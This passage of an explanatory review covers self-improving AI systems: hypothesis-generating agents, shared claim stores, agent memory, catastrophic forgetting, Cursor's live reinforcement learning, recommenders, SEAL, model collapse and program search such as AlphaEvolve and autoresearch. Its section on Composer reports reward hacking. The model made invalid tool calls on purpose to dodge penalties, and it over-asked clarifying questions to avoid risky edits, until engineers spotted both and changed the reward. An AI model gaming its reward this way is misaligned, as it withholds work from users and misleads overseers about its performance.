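### What a hit is worth

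Nobody ran experiments to test the hypotheses. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored each pairing of a hypothesis with a later paper from 1 to 10 for how well they matched, and GPT-4o rechecked the promising pairs. Scores of 6 or more counted as hits. The models received each paper's title, abstract and first 2,000 characters. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that no researchers rated the hypotheses.

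Some of the hits may be accidents. If the judges wrongly pass one unrelated pair in 1,000, and each hypothesis is compared with 30 later papers, 3% of hypotheses would hit by chance, which is the baseline's entire hit rate. The same judges scored both methods, so chance alone wouldn't favour one unless its hypotheses were vaguer and easier to match. Scoring hypotheses against papers from the wrong topic would measure the accidental rate directly.

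The model may also have seen some of the answers during training. Tao and colleagues state that the training data of all their models end in 2024 or earlier, but the only specific date they give for the generating model is before the second quarter of 2025, so it could have trained on papers from early 2025. Of the four hits they describe in detail, three match papers from January or February 2025. The fourth, about making a common training method more stable, matches a paper from February 2026, so it is more convincing.

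Even the convincing cases have a related problem. A hypothesis with a simulated date of March 2024 came from a model trained on later text, so the model could draw on months of research that its notes did not contain. Tao and colleagues found that hits came an average of 404 days before the matching paper, but they counted from the simulated date, so the real lead was probably shorter.

The system also reportedly predicts best where a field is converging. When several recent papers had reached similar conclusions, 3.8% of its hypotheses hit, compared with 0.8% when new evidence contradicted old findings. These percentages may rest on very few cases.

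The detailed breakdown covers 892 hypotheses from the version with labelled changes, of which only 12 hit. All 12 are in other categories, such as links between subfields, which leaves none for convergence. The 3.8% must therefore come from a different set of hypotheses, or one of the figures is wrong.

The broader pattern has somewhat better support. Ten of the 12 hits came from the half of the topics where the hypotheses changed least between the first and last windows, and the system struggled most with fast-moving uses of language models. This limits its value for an agent looking for better algorithms. Tao and colleagues note that joining in adds least where a field is already converging, since other groups will probably publish the idea anyway.

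### A shared store of claims

The Large Knowledge Model, by Huang and colleagues, lets many agents search a single store of about 1.4 billion claims from papers across the sciences. For each paper, a language model extracts the questions, the conclusions, the reasoning behind each conclusion, the conditions under which it holds, and its weak points. It extracted 12 chains of reasoning and 4 weak points from the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. One weak point is that the translation results came from single training runs.

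The work needed to add a paper depends on the paper's length, not on the size of the store, because the system doesn't rewrite existing entries. Huang and colleagues' audit for hallucinated claims didn't measure what the model had left out. Evidence in figures, tables and equations is especially easy to miss.

The store seems to be good at finding papers that contradict a claim. On a benchmark of scientific claims, it found 68% of the known contradicting papers, while the benchmark's own search tool found 47%. However, people labelled only 460 of the 1,125 reference pairs, and AI models labelled the rest. Agents can't yet add their own results to the store. Huang and colleagues plan to allow this, which would preserve failed experiments that nobody publishes.

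### An agent's own notes

Other systems give each agent a private memory of its projects. *AutoSci* (Qian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that runs research projects from the first reading to the finished paper. Its long-term memory holds linked pages on papers, concepts, methods and similar subjects. Its active memory holds the current project's ideas, experiments, drafts and reviews, each with a status such as "running" or "failed". When a project ends, the agent copies its findings, failed attempts and open problems into long-term memory.

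Ordinary code checks the format and links of every new entry, and a separate reviewer agent checks whether the evidence supports the entry and whether it fits with the existing memory. Entries that fail either check go into quarantine. A periodic clean-up archives stale pages, merges related ones and proposes new links.

Qian and colleagues tested AutoSci on two projects, one on speeding up code for graphics chips and one on drug discovery. An automated reviewing service scored the resulting papers 6.3 and 5.8 out of 10. The agent built up its knowledge of each field from new papers, but neither project tested whether this memory helps, because they ran no comparison with it switched off.

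*Harnessing Agents for Autonomous Research and Human-in-the-Loop Refinement* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents PaperClaw, which keeps one set of files per project and rewrites them in place instead of adding to a log. The agent therefore can't act on an old version by mistake, but a bad rewrite can erase a good note unless somebody keeps copies.

### Repeats, conflicts and old notes

Any knowledge store that grows for years will collect findings that repeat, contradict or replace earlier ones, and the systems handle them quite differently.

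| System | The same finding again | A conflicting finding | An outdated entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| NELL (2010) | Can count as further support | Category rules can block it | Stays |
| Continuous Knowledge Metabolism | Becomes evidence for the existing claim | Both stay, with a tag | No separate check |
| Large Knowledge Model | Merges only if the wording is identical | Both stay, and a search can group them | Stays beside newer claims |
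| AutoSci | A clean-up can merge related pages | The reviewer agent can block it | A clean-up can archive it |

A system can merge too many claims or too few. Software that compares meanings would rate "averaging helps on long texts" and "averaging helps on short texts" as very similar, but merging them would lose the condition that matters. The Large Knowledge Model avoids this by merging only identically worded claims, which leaves paraphrases of one finding as separate claims. If three reviews repeat the result of one experiment, an agent that counts claims could mistake it for four independent results.

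Blocking new entries that conflict with stored ones protects a knowledge store against bad input, but it favours whatever arrived first. If an agent's early note is wrong, a correct result that contradicts it will be blocked. Continuous Knowledge Metabolism avoids this by keeping both, which leaves the agent to decide which one to trust.

Outdated notes accumulate quickly if nobody removes them. Suppose an agent adds the same number of notes every month, and 2% of those still accurate go out of date each month. After three years, about 28% of the notes would be outdated, and a search that returned ten at random would include at least one outdated note 96% of the time. The agent would need dates on its notes and a reason to recheck the ones it relies on most.

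### Does stored knowledge improve later work?

Huang and colleagues ran one of the cleaner tests, keeping the answering model, GPT-5.4, the same and changing only where it could look things up. The table shows the percentage of questions it answered correctly in chemistry (ChemBench), medicine (PubMedQA) and college-level science (SciBench).

| Source | ChemBench | PubMedQA | SciBench |
|---|---|---|---|
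| None | 64.8 | 77.2 | 76.2 |
| arXiv search | 71.1 | 76.6 | 87.1 |
| Commercial search service | 72.8 | 81.2 | 88.6 |
| Large Knowledge Model | 74.1 | 81.4 | 90.9 |

Looking things up clearly helped, but most of the gain didn't depend on the special store. The commercial service accounts for 8.0 of the 9.3 points gained in chemistry, and in medicine the store and the service differ by one question out of 500. Searching arXiv for medical questions gave three fewer correct answers than no search. That difference could be chance, but the search didn't help, probably because arXiv holds little clinical research.

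A second comparison tested the value of the stored reasoning. Two versions of a system wrote answers from the same ten papers, but one also received the reasoning that the store had extracted from the top three. That version's citation score, which combines how many citations were right with how many statements had a citation, was about five points higher on both test sets. So the stored reasoning helped beyond the papers alone, at least for writing cited answers.

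Testing whether an agent does a job better because of earlier jobs is harder. *Continual Learning Exam* (Zhao, Tu and colleagues, October 2026) introduces a benchmark for this. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks from their own fields, each with five levels that build on one another. An agent must pass each level to reach the next. In one task, an engineer has to review bug fixes for a processor design, diagnose a faulty counter, adapt the fixes, check their security and write a notice for customers. The model's weights stay fixed, but the agent keeps its notes and skills from one task to the next.

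The best of 17 set-ups, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in the company's Claude Code harness, passed 47.7% of the 600 levels and completed 28 of the 120 tasks. The 47.7% counts levels it never reached as failures. Going by the pass rates, it reached 378 levels and passed 286 of them, or 76%. The 76% doesn't show that earlier levels helped with later ones, because an agent gets far in the tasks it was already good at.

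Grading may have lowered the scores too. A submission passes only if it meets every criterion, and there are about 27 per level. The AI grader's judgments matched people's on 96.9% of criteria. If its errors were independent and equally likely on every criterion, a flawless submission would pass only 42% of the time. The best agent passed 79% of first levels with a single attempt, so the real errors must fail fewer flawless submissions than that estimate implies, but they probably still lowered some scores.

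Giving agents feedback and a second attempt raised the median set-up's score by 5.3 points, but that gain came from the feedback and the retry together, not from memory. The choice of harness made a larger difference. With the same six models, the open-source harness Hermes-Agent passed 28% of levels on average and OpenClaw passed 17%, though the two differ in much more than how they store notes.

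The comparison in *Beyond Final Scores* is still the closest thing to a test with memory on and off. In it, experience from other tasks helped most models but not all. Zhao and colleagues say that their exam would need a matched run in which the agent's knowledge returns to its starting state before each task. That run should cost only about $721, the cost of the full run of the best set-up with feedback.

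## Can a model keep learning from live data?

The agents in *Continual Learning Exam* could learn only through their notes. Their models' weights stayed fixed, as they do in most language models after release.

*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why it is hard for a model to keep learning from live data. Retraining the model from scratch on a larger dataset works, but costs too much to do often. Updating the existing model is cheaper, but repeated updates damage the abilities it already had. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and first described it in neural networks in 1989.

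### Why new training damages old abilities

Many of a language model's skills share the same weights, and training on new data moves those weights in whatever direction reduces errors on that data.

Suppose a model has a single weight w. Its error on an old task is (w − 1)², and its error on a new task is (w − 3)². After training on the old task, w is 1. Training only on the new task moves w to 3, and the error on the old task rises from 0 to 4.

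The oldest remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new data. With equal amounts of each, training minimises the sum of the two errors and ends at w = 2, with an error of 1 on both tasks. Real models have billions of weights and can often fit both tasks much better than this. According to *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026), earlier studies found that large-scale pretraining reduces forgetting but doesn't eliminate it.

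Replay needs the old data, which people who adapt somebody else's model usually don't have. Another method, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered to the old task. In the example, training would minimise (w − 3)² + λ(w − 1)², where λ is large for important weights and near zero for the rest. *DYNA* (2026) lists both methods but avoids the problem by storing new facts outside the model, as the note-keeping systems do.

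A third approach freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra numbers, called an adapter. The developer can remove the adapter if something goes wrong, but while it is switched on, it can still change the model's answers on old tasks.

The last remedy is regular retraining. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) starts every round from the same base model and trains it on all the checked data so far, so damage can't pass from one version to the next. Because each round repeats the earlier data, ten rounds that each add one equal-sized batch process 55 batches in total, while ten ordinary updates process 10.

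Some forgetting may be easier to prevent. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, froze different parts of language models during training and found that forgetting was concentrated in the numbers the model uses to score each token as a possible next token. Tokens that rarely appear in the new data were affected most. If a model trains on Korean text, for example, English tokens are almost never the correct next token, so training keeps pushing their scores down. A one-line change to the optimizer, the rule that turns errors into weight changes, removed between 39% and 68% of the forgetting in seven of eight test settings. The eighth was unstable. Repairing the same numbers after training recovered less than 5%.

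Behrouz and colleagues propose a larger change, with "wake" and "sleep" phases. While awake, the model stores new information in parts that change quickly. During sleep it takes in little or no new information, activates unused parameters and trains them to reproduce what the fast parts learned, so the new knowledge doesn't overwrite the old. It then practises on examples that it generates itself. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, a model using this method forgot almost nothing as it learned to translate one unfamiliar language after another, while a model trained the standard way forgot the earlier languages.

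### From a user's reaction to a new version

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, has been training its models on users' reactions since at least 2025. SpaceX bought the company in August 2026. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build in November. The figures below come from Cursor's own staff.

Cursor began with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept with one key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports that Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, so the company has a lot of data on which suggestions people accept.

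Jain explains the training with a simplified reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has a chance p of being accepted, its average reward is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The reward is positive only when p is above 25%, so a model trained to maximise it will show a suggestion only when p is above that threshold.

Training then applies a standard formula for reinforcement learning, which is learning from rewards:

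∇J = E[∇log π(a|s) · R(s, a)]

Here s is the state of the user's code, a is the model's action, π(a|s) is the probability the model gave that action, and R is the reward. ∇J is the direction to move the weights to raise the average reward J. Actions with positive rewards become more likely, and those with negative rewards less likely.

The average E has to cover the current model's actions. After an update, the existing data come from the old model, so Cursor has to release the new one to users and collect new data before it can take the next step. One round took 1.5 to 2 hours.

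The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted almost the same number of suggestions as before, and the gain came from showing fewer bad ones. If the old acceptance rate was 25%, rejected suggestions fell from 75 to about 54 for every 100 that the old model would have shown.

Cursor later applied the idea to Composer, a model that does longer jobs, such as editing files and running commands. Most of Composer's training takes place in simulated coding environments. These can copy a computer fairly well, but the person using it is much harder to simulate.

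In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described a cycle that uses real people instead:

1. The editor records how users respond to the current version, and the system collects billions of tokens of these interactions.
2. Software converts the responses into rewards.
3. Training adjusts all of the model's weights.
4. The new version takes a set of tests, including the company's own CursorBench.
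5. If no score has dropped significantly, the new version goes to users.

The cycle takes about five hours. Cursor tested the results by giving different versions of Composer 1.5 to different users. Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and response times fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't give the starting rates or the margins of error. If the changes are relative and, for example, 80% of edits survived before, about 82% would survive now.

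The fourth step protects against forgetting only if the tests cover the affected skill and compare each new version with older ones as well as the one just before it. One version every five hours comes to 144 versions a month. If each lost 0.1 points on some skill, too little for a test to detect, the total loss would be about 14 points.

Cursor still makes ordinary releases alongside the live training. It credits the gains in a later version, Composer 2.5, to more training, more complex simulated environments and new learning methods.

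### How Composer gamed its reward

Jackson and colleagues describe two cases in which Composer learned to avoid a penalty by not doing the work.

Composer uses tools to read files and run commands, and the training system originally threw out any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail the task. In the formula above, throwing out an example has the same effect as giving it a reward of zero. If success earned 1 and failure −1, a real attempt with a 30% chance of success would earn −0.4 on average, so an invalid call would be better. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

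The second case was harder to spot. Part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, so it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. It began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Such questions are often useful, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too many, and the editing rate would have dropped sharply without a correction. The engineers noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

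The share of edits that users keep can't reveal this kind of gaming. Suppose users keep 80 of every 100 edits. If the model skips the ten riskiest, of which users would have kept four, they keep 76 of 90, or 84%. The share rises even though users get four fewer useful edits.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training than in simulation, because real users notice when a task isn't done. That holds for failures that users see quickly. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour, so code that looks fine but breaks three months later would still earn a good reward.

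### Recommenders have done this for years

Services that recommend videos, music or adverts often train their models continuously. *CS3* (2026) describes one such system and calls the practice widely adopted in industry. The system shows an item, waits a set time for the user to react, turns the result into a training example, and regularly copies the updated weights to the live model.

*Monolith* (Liu, Zou et al., 2022) describes how ByteDance updates a recommender from live data. Most of the model's weights sit in a table with a row of numbers for each user and each item. A click changes only the rows involved, so the system can copy just those rows to the live model every minute or so, and the weights outside the table once a day. In the paper's example, 100,000 changed rows take up about 400 megabytes, while a whole model takes up several terabytes.

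"Monolith: Real Time Recommendation System With Collisionless Embedding Table" reports tests of frequent updates on a public dataset of advert clicks. The tests measured AUC, the chance that the model ranks a clicked advert above an unclicked one. AUC was about 79.4% without updates, 79.66% with updates every five hours, 79.78% with hourly updates and 79.80% with half-hourly updates, so updating every five hours gave most of the benefit. In a live test on one of ByteDance's advert models, updates improved AUC far more, by 14% to 18% on each of seven days, perhaps because real adverts change faster than those in the dataset.

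By 2025 the main difficulty was moving updated data between machines. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates*, found that more than 10% of the embedding table in a ByteDance system changed within ten minutes. Copying 10% of a 200-terabyte table over a typical network takes more than 26 minutes. They therefore trained small adapters on the machines that serve the recommendations, which avoids most of the copying.

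Yandex Music now continuously trains its recommender, a transformer like those used in language models, on live listening data. *Sona Technical Report* (2026) reports a median of 45 minutes from a listening event to an updated live model, with new weights deployed every ten minutes. In a live test, the new recommender raised the number of active users by 4.53%. But it replaced a chain of older models, so the gain doesn't show how much continuous training contributed.

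Forgetting is less of a problem for recommenders than for language models. Changing one song's row doesn't affect the others, and some forgetting is useful because tastes change. Monolith deletes rows for users and items that have been inactive for long enough. But older data still matter. Training Sona on eight weeks of listening rather than one raised the share of target tracks among its first ten predictions from 18% to 25%. To give it a longer memory, its developers also train it partly to copy the rankings of a larger model that has learned from a year of logs.

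### Models that write their own lessons

A click shows what someone prefers, but an agent that reads research also needs to learn facts. Training on the text alone works badly. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (*Self-Adapting Language Models*, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on short passages and then asked it questions about them with the passages removed. Training raised its accuracy only from 32.7% to 33.5%.

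SEAL has a model write its own study material. Given a passage, the model lists implications and restatements of it, then trains on them. An outer loop rewards the model for material that leads to better answers, so it learns to write better material. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly after learning one passage at a time and after learning 200 passages together.

| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
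|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the model's own notes, no practice at writing them | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and notes by SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

A model learns more from a passage if it trains on a rewritten version, and more still if it has practiced rewriting. Even so, after training on SEAL's notes, the model got more than half the questions wrong, though it can easily understand the same passages when they are in its context window. When Zweiger and colleagues trained it on passages one after another, its accuracy on the earlier ones gradually declined.

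SEAL's outer loop is slow because scoring one set of notes means training and testing a copy of the model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. A round with 50 passages and five attempts at each would take two to three hours in sequence. SEAL also needs ready-made questions about every passage, and a newly published paper doesn't come with any.

Synapse, a method from Georgia Tech, uses another language model to write the lessons. Inc. Russia reported in November 2026 that Synapse's developers tested it on invented events set between 2030 and 2035, so that no model could have seen the answers. With Meta's Llama 3.1, it reached 73.67% accuracy, compared with 63.32% for one of the best alternatives. Updated models sometimes got exact figures wrong, such as a hurricane's wind speed, and searching a database worked better for those. An agent that improves algorithms often needs exact figures, such as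 the learning rate a paper used, so it would still need its notes.

### Model collapse

Training on text that models wrote can also cause model collapse, which is different from forgetting. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) attributes collapse to models repeatedly learning from generated data, and forgetting to new tasks interfering with old ones. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) points out that models can train on generated data unintentionally, since a growing share of web text is AI-generated.

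In the best-known result, from 2024, Shumailov and colleagues found that repeated training on generated data gradually removes rare cases and reduces variety, as *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) recounts. Suppose one in 1,000 real emails is of some unusual type. If a model copies the real proportions perfectly and generates 1,000 emails for its successor, there is a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that none will be of that type. Neither the successor nor any later model would then have an example of it to learn from.

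Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that the outcome can be very different if each round adds generated data to the real data rather than replacing them. A simple case shows why. Each model estimates an average from n examples, then generates n new examples around its own estimate. Every batch adds a random error with variance v. If each model sees only the previous model's output, the errors add up, and the k-th model's error has variance kv. If every batch stays in the pool, the k-th batch makes up only 1/k of it, and the variance is

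v(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²)

This never exceeds about 1.64v, however many rounds follow.

| Number of batches | Only the latest batch | All batches kept | All batches real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1v | 1v | 1v |
| 10 | 10v | 1.55v | 0.1v |
| 100 | 100v | 1.63v | 0.01v |

Keeping the real data therefore stops the error from growing without limit, but in this example the generated data never make the model better. Whether this counts as preventing collapse depends on the definition. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* defines collapse as an error significantly larger than the same amount of natural data would give. By that standard, the model that keeps everything has also collapsed, because its error after 100 batches is 163 times as large as with real data.

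*Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* cites a 2025 result by Barzilai and Shamir showing that even accumulating data avoids collapse only under certain mathematical assumptions. It also cites research in which biased selection of examples sped up collapse. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) tested diffusion models, the type behind many image generators, and found that their output stayed stable when 90% of each round's data were fresh and real.

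A model can still learn from generated data if the data comes with outside information. Composer trains on its own output, but the rewards come from users. SEAL's notes start from a human-written passage, and its questions have reference answers. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, a strong separate labeller supplies checked answers to the system's generated questions. Sona's developers keep listening data from their test models out of training, because that data would feed the models' own choices back into training.

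### Who changes the learning rule

In the formula by Zhou and colleagues, a loop is recursive only if it also works on its own improvement procedure, Φ. A system can run the same Φ on new data for years, keeping up with events and its users' tastes, without being recursive. *Continual Learning Exam* makes the same distinction for language-model agents.

At Cursor, the model's weights change as often as every five hours, but engineers write Φ. Their two repairs to the reward improved Φ, and people noticed the problems and designed the fixes. Recommenders work similarly. Their weights update automatically, while engineers, and lately some AI agents, redesign the model.

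SEAL goes a little further, because the model learns to write better training data, which is part of Φ. A follow-up, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), points out that a "self-edit" could in principle be any code, including a new way of learning. In practice, SEAL's edits contain only training data and settings such as the learning rate, and a fixed rule applies them. SEAL's gains also shrank after two rounds of practice. Google's sleep method also has a fixed architecture and training rules that people defined. Some recent models skip training and edit their weights directly, as The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes.

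For the spam filter, learning from live data would mean retraining every night on the day's emails. That would help it catch new kinds of spam, but an agent or a person would still have to propose and test a change like adding weight averaging to the training script.

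## Can AI find better algorithms?

In program search, a language model proposes changes to a piece of code, an automated evaluator scores each new version, and the better versions become the starting point for the next proposals. Google has used it to cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1%. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, used it to find changes that trained a small language model 11% faster. The reliability of such gains depends on the evaluator, because a search that tries hundreds of changes will keep some that scored well by luck.

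### How program search works

Researchers had already used language models to rewrite programs for simulated robots when Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built FunSearch in 2023. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, showed that the approach could make progress on open mathematical problems. A person supplies a starting program, which can be trivial, and an evaluator. The rest is a short loop:

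```
archive = [(first_program, evaluate(first_program))]

while budget remains:
    parents = choose_good_programs(archive)
    child   = model.rewrite(parents)
    if child runs and its output is valid:
        archive.add(child, evaluate(child))

return the best program in archive
```

One of FunSearch's test problems was bin packing, in which items of different sizes arrive one at a time and a program must put each into a bin immediately, using as few bins as possible. The researchers wrote everything except one short function, which gives each bin a priority for the next item. The model rewrote only that function, so it didn't waste attempts on code that already worked.

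For each proposal, the model receives two earlier versions of the function, the worse one first, and writes a third. Seeing both lets it build on whatever made the second one better. The evaluator runs the new version on a set of inputs and combines the scores. The system discards programs that crash, run too long or give invalid output, so most of the model's mistakes waste only a little computing time.

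If the system always chose its best program as the next parent, it could get stuck on one that no small change improves, even though a very different program would do better. FunSearch therefore divides its archive into "islands" that develop separately. Every four hours, it empties the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with the top program from a surviving island.

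Within an island, FunSearch groups programs that have identical scores on every input. It picks group i, with combined score sᵢ, with probability

Pᵢ = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T)

The temperature, T, sets how strongly the choice favours high-scoring groups. If three groups score 10, 9 and 8, a temperature of 1 gives them chances of about 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.5, the chances are about 87%, 12% and 2%. FunSearch lowers T as an island fills up and then resets it, so the search alternates between exploring and refining. Within the chosen group, it favours shorter programs.

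FunSearch trained its bin-packing rule on problems of one size, and the researchers then tested the rule on larger ones. On the largest standard problems, it used 2.5% more bins than a theoretical lower bound, compared with 4.9% more for the common "best fit" rule. FunSearch also found a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three on a line, larger than any previously known. Only 4 of 140 runs found it, but the result is still sound because anyone can check the points.

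### AlphaEvolve and Google's own computers

FunSearch needed about a million samples from a small model and could evolve only one short function. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, can rewrite whole files in any programming language and needs only thousands of samples, according to Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025). AlphaEvolve combines a fast model, which supplies many ideas, with a slower, stronger one that occasionally supplies better ones. Its archive still divides programs into islands, and adds ideas from MAP-Elites, an algorithm that preserves the best program of each kind. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples of what can define a kind.

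AlphaEvolve can use about 100 hours of computing time to test a single proposal, so it runs shorter tests first. If a one-hour test eliminates 90% of 1,000 proposals, testing takes 11,000 hours in total instead of 100,000. However, the shorter test may eliminate a change that helps only at full scale.

Novikov and colleagues removed AlphaEvolve's components one at a time and reran it on a matrix problem. Every removal made the results worse. Without the archive, for example, the model always started from the same program. Another component lets the model write and improve parts of its own instructions during the search, which slightly changes the improvement procedure, Φ.

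The most relevant results improve the hardware and training of AI models. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so these gains benefit the models it uses.

| What AlphaEvolve changed | Gain | How Google checked it |
|---|---|---|
| How to split a matrix multiplication used to train Gemini | 23% faster operation, 1% less training time | Input sizes that the search had not used |
| Attention, a core operation in language models, on graphics chips | 32% faster, plus 15% for the code around it | Random inputs during the search, then human experts |
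| Which machine in a data centre gets each job | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing power | Recent workloads that the search had not used, then live measurement |
| A circuit in Google's AI chip, the TPU | Removes unnecessary bits; no figure | Chip designers confirmed that it still computes correctly |

The first row is about multiplying matrices too large for the chip's fastest memory, which the program has to do in blocks. Blocks that are too small waste time on moving data, and blocks that are too large don't fit. AlphaEvolve rewrote the rule that picks the block sizes. The mathematics stayed the same, so a bad rule could slow the program down but couldn't make its results wrong.

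The 23% speedup shortened training by only 1% because this operation takes up little of the training time. If the operation now runs in 1/1.23 of its previous time, it takes about 19% less time, so it must have accounted for about 5% of training (0.05 × 0.19 ≈ 0.01). Even if the operation took no time at all, the saving would be only about 5%. Larger gains would require improving many operations or finding a method that needs less training.

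The scheduling rule shows how simple a useful discovery can be. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a new job would use, and m the share of its free memory. The machine's score is

−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and the job goes to the highest-scoring machine. The last two terms favour machines where the job would use up both resources evenly. A job that takes 10% of each scores −2.2, while one that takes 10% of the processors and 40% of the memory scores −4.75. This keeps machines from running out of memory while their processors sit idle.

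The circuit improvement may have made no difference to the finished chip, because other design tools found the same simplification later in the process. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the system had become a regular tool for designing TPUs. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist for AI, said it had proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that the next generation of the chip includes it, but gave no figure for the gain. AlphaEvolve also took two days to find better rules for managing fast temporary storage, a task that had previously taken people months. Outside Google, the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models, and the software company Schrödinger used it to train its chemistry models about four times faster.

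All these figures come from Google, which sells AlphaEvolve and opened it to all Google Cloud customers in July 2026 (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*). A list of successes also leaves out how many attempts failed. The method doesn't depend on Google, though. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

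People still do much of the work outside the automated loop. Google DeepMind's original announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reports that most of the 50-odd mathematical problems took only hours to set up. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes subject experts who spent many months finding constraints they had not written down and working out which scores led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

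AlphaEvolve helped improve the models behind it, but people chose the targets, wrote the evaluators and approved the results. It didn't redesign its own search loop. The Darwin Gödel Machine, by contrast, applies this kind of search to an agent's own code.

### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026 Karpathy released autoresearch, which applies program search to the code that trains a language model. It is much simpler than AlphaEvolve. According to adlrocha's *Auto-research*, the system uses three files. The first prepares the data and sets the evaluation, and the agent may not change it. The second contains the model and its training procedure, which the agent edits. The third holds a person's instructions. After each edit, the system trains the model for exactly five minutes, tests it on text outside the training data, and keeps or reverts the edit. This allows about twelve experiments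 an hour.

The score is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of the test text. A model that predicts text better needs fewer bits, so lower is better.

Kahn (2026), in *'The Karpathy Loop'*, reports that Karpathy left the agent running for two days. It ran about 700 experiments and found about 20 changes that helped. He then applied them to a larger model, which had 24 layers instead of the 12 used in the search, according to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026). The time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

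The agent was improving a much smaller model, not itself. The smaller model's training code is only 630 lines long, far shorter than a leading AI company's. Karpathy acknowledged that the work would be more complex at that scale but called it "just engineering", and expected every leading AI company to do it. Kahn also reports that Tobias Lütke, chief executive of the online shopping company Shopify, ran autoresearch overnight to improve an AI model on company data and saw a 19% gain after 37 experiments.

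Karpathy acknowledged that some of the gains from one session didn't appear in the next, and adlrocha quotes him as saying, "These things are fragile." He also noted that hundreds of experiments scored on the same text could produce changes that work well on that text but on little else.

### How luck passes for progress

If none of the 700 changes had any effect, each would still have a 2.3% chance of beating the baseline by more than two standard deviations of the random variation in scores. An agent that kept every change above that threshold would keep about 16 useless changes (700 × 0.023), close to the 20 that Karpathy's agent kept.

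The remedy is to train and score the 16 again, with a new random start and fresh test text. Each has another 2.3% chance of passing, so on average about 0.4 of them will pass again (16 × 0.023). If the second test reused the old text, changes that only suited that text could pass again.

A retest can also eliminate real improvements. Suppose 20 of the 700 changes help, each by exactly two standard deviations. About ten of them pass the first test, along with about 16 useless ones. A single retest leaves about five real improvements and fewer than one useless change. Averaging four new runs for each candidate works much better because it halves the standard deviation. If the threshold is two of these smaller standard deviations, nearly all ten real improvements pass, and still fewer than one useless change does. This takes about 100 runs on top of the 700.

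Autoresearch's rule is stricter than a fixed threshold, because each change has to beat the best score so far, and that score rises with every lucky result. By the same calculation as for the spam filter, 700 useless changes would set about six new records. If Karpathy's agent followed this rule throughout, luck alone is unlikely to explain 20 new records.

The 11% is better evidence because Karpathy measured it on a model twice as deep and against a different target, so changes that only suited the small model's test text would probably not have helped. The result supports the 20 changes as a group, but some of them could be useless or even harmful, with the others making up for them. Checking this would require removing the changes one at a time and training several models each time.

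The rules of the public leaderboard for nanochat, Karpathy's model-training project, guard against some of these problems. A model must beat GPT-2's score on a separate set of tests, and a change must work for models of different depths.

Other groups build their checks in from the start. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Épi*, describe a research agent that works on mathematical problems across many sessions. Before a search begins, they fix the evaluator and a "gain floor", the smallest improvement that counts. For a quantity to minimise, with previous record b, the agent's new result x counts only if

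V(x) = 1 and b − f(x) ≥ δ

where V(x) = 1 means that the result passes every validity check, f(x) is its score and δ is the floor. Épi produced 120 records this way, 97 of them for packing shapes into a container. In one, it fitted 34 pentagons into a triangle whose sides were 0.04% shorter than in the previous best arrangement. Even so small a gain is real, because a computer can check the arrangement precisely. In machine learning, random variation between training runs could easily hide or imitate a gain of that size.

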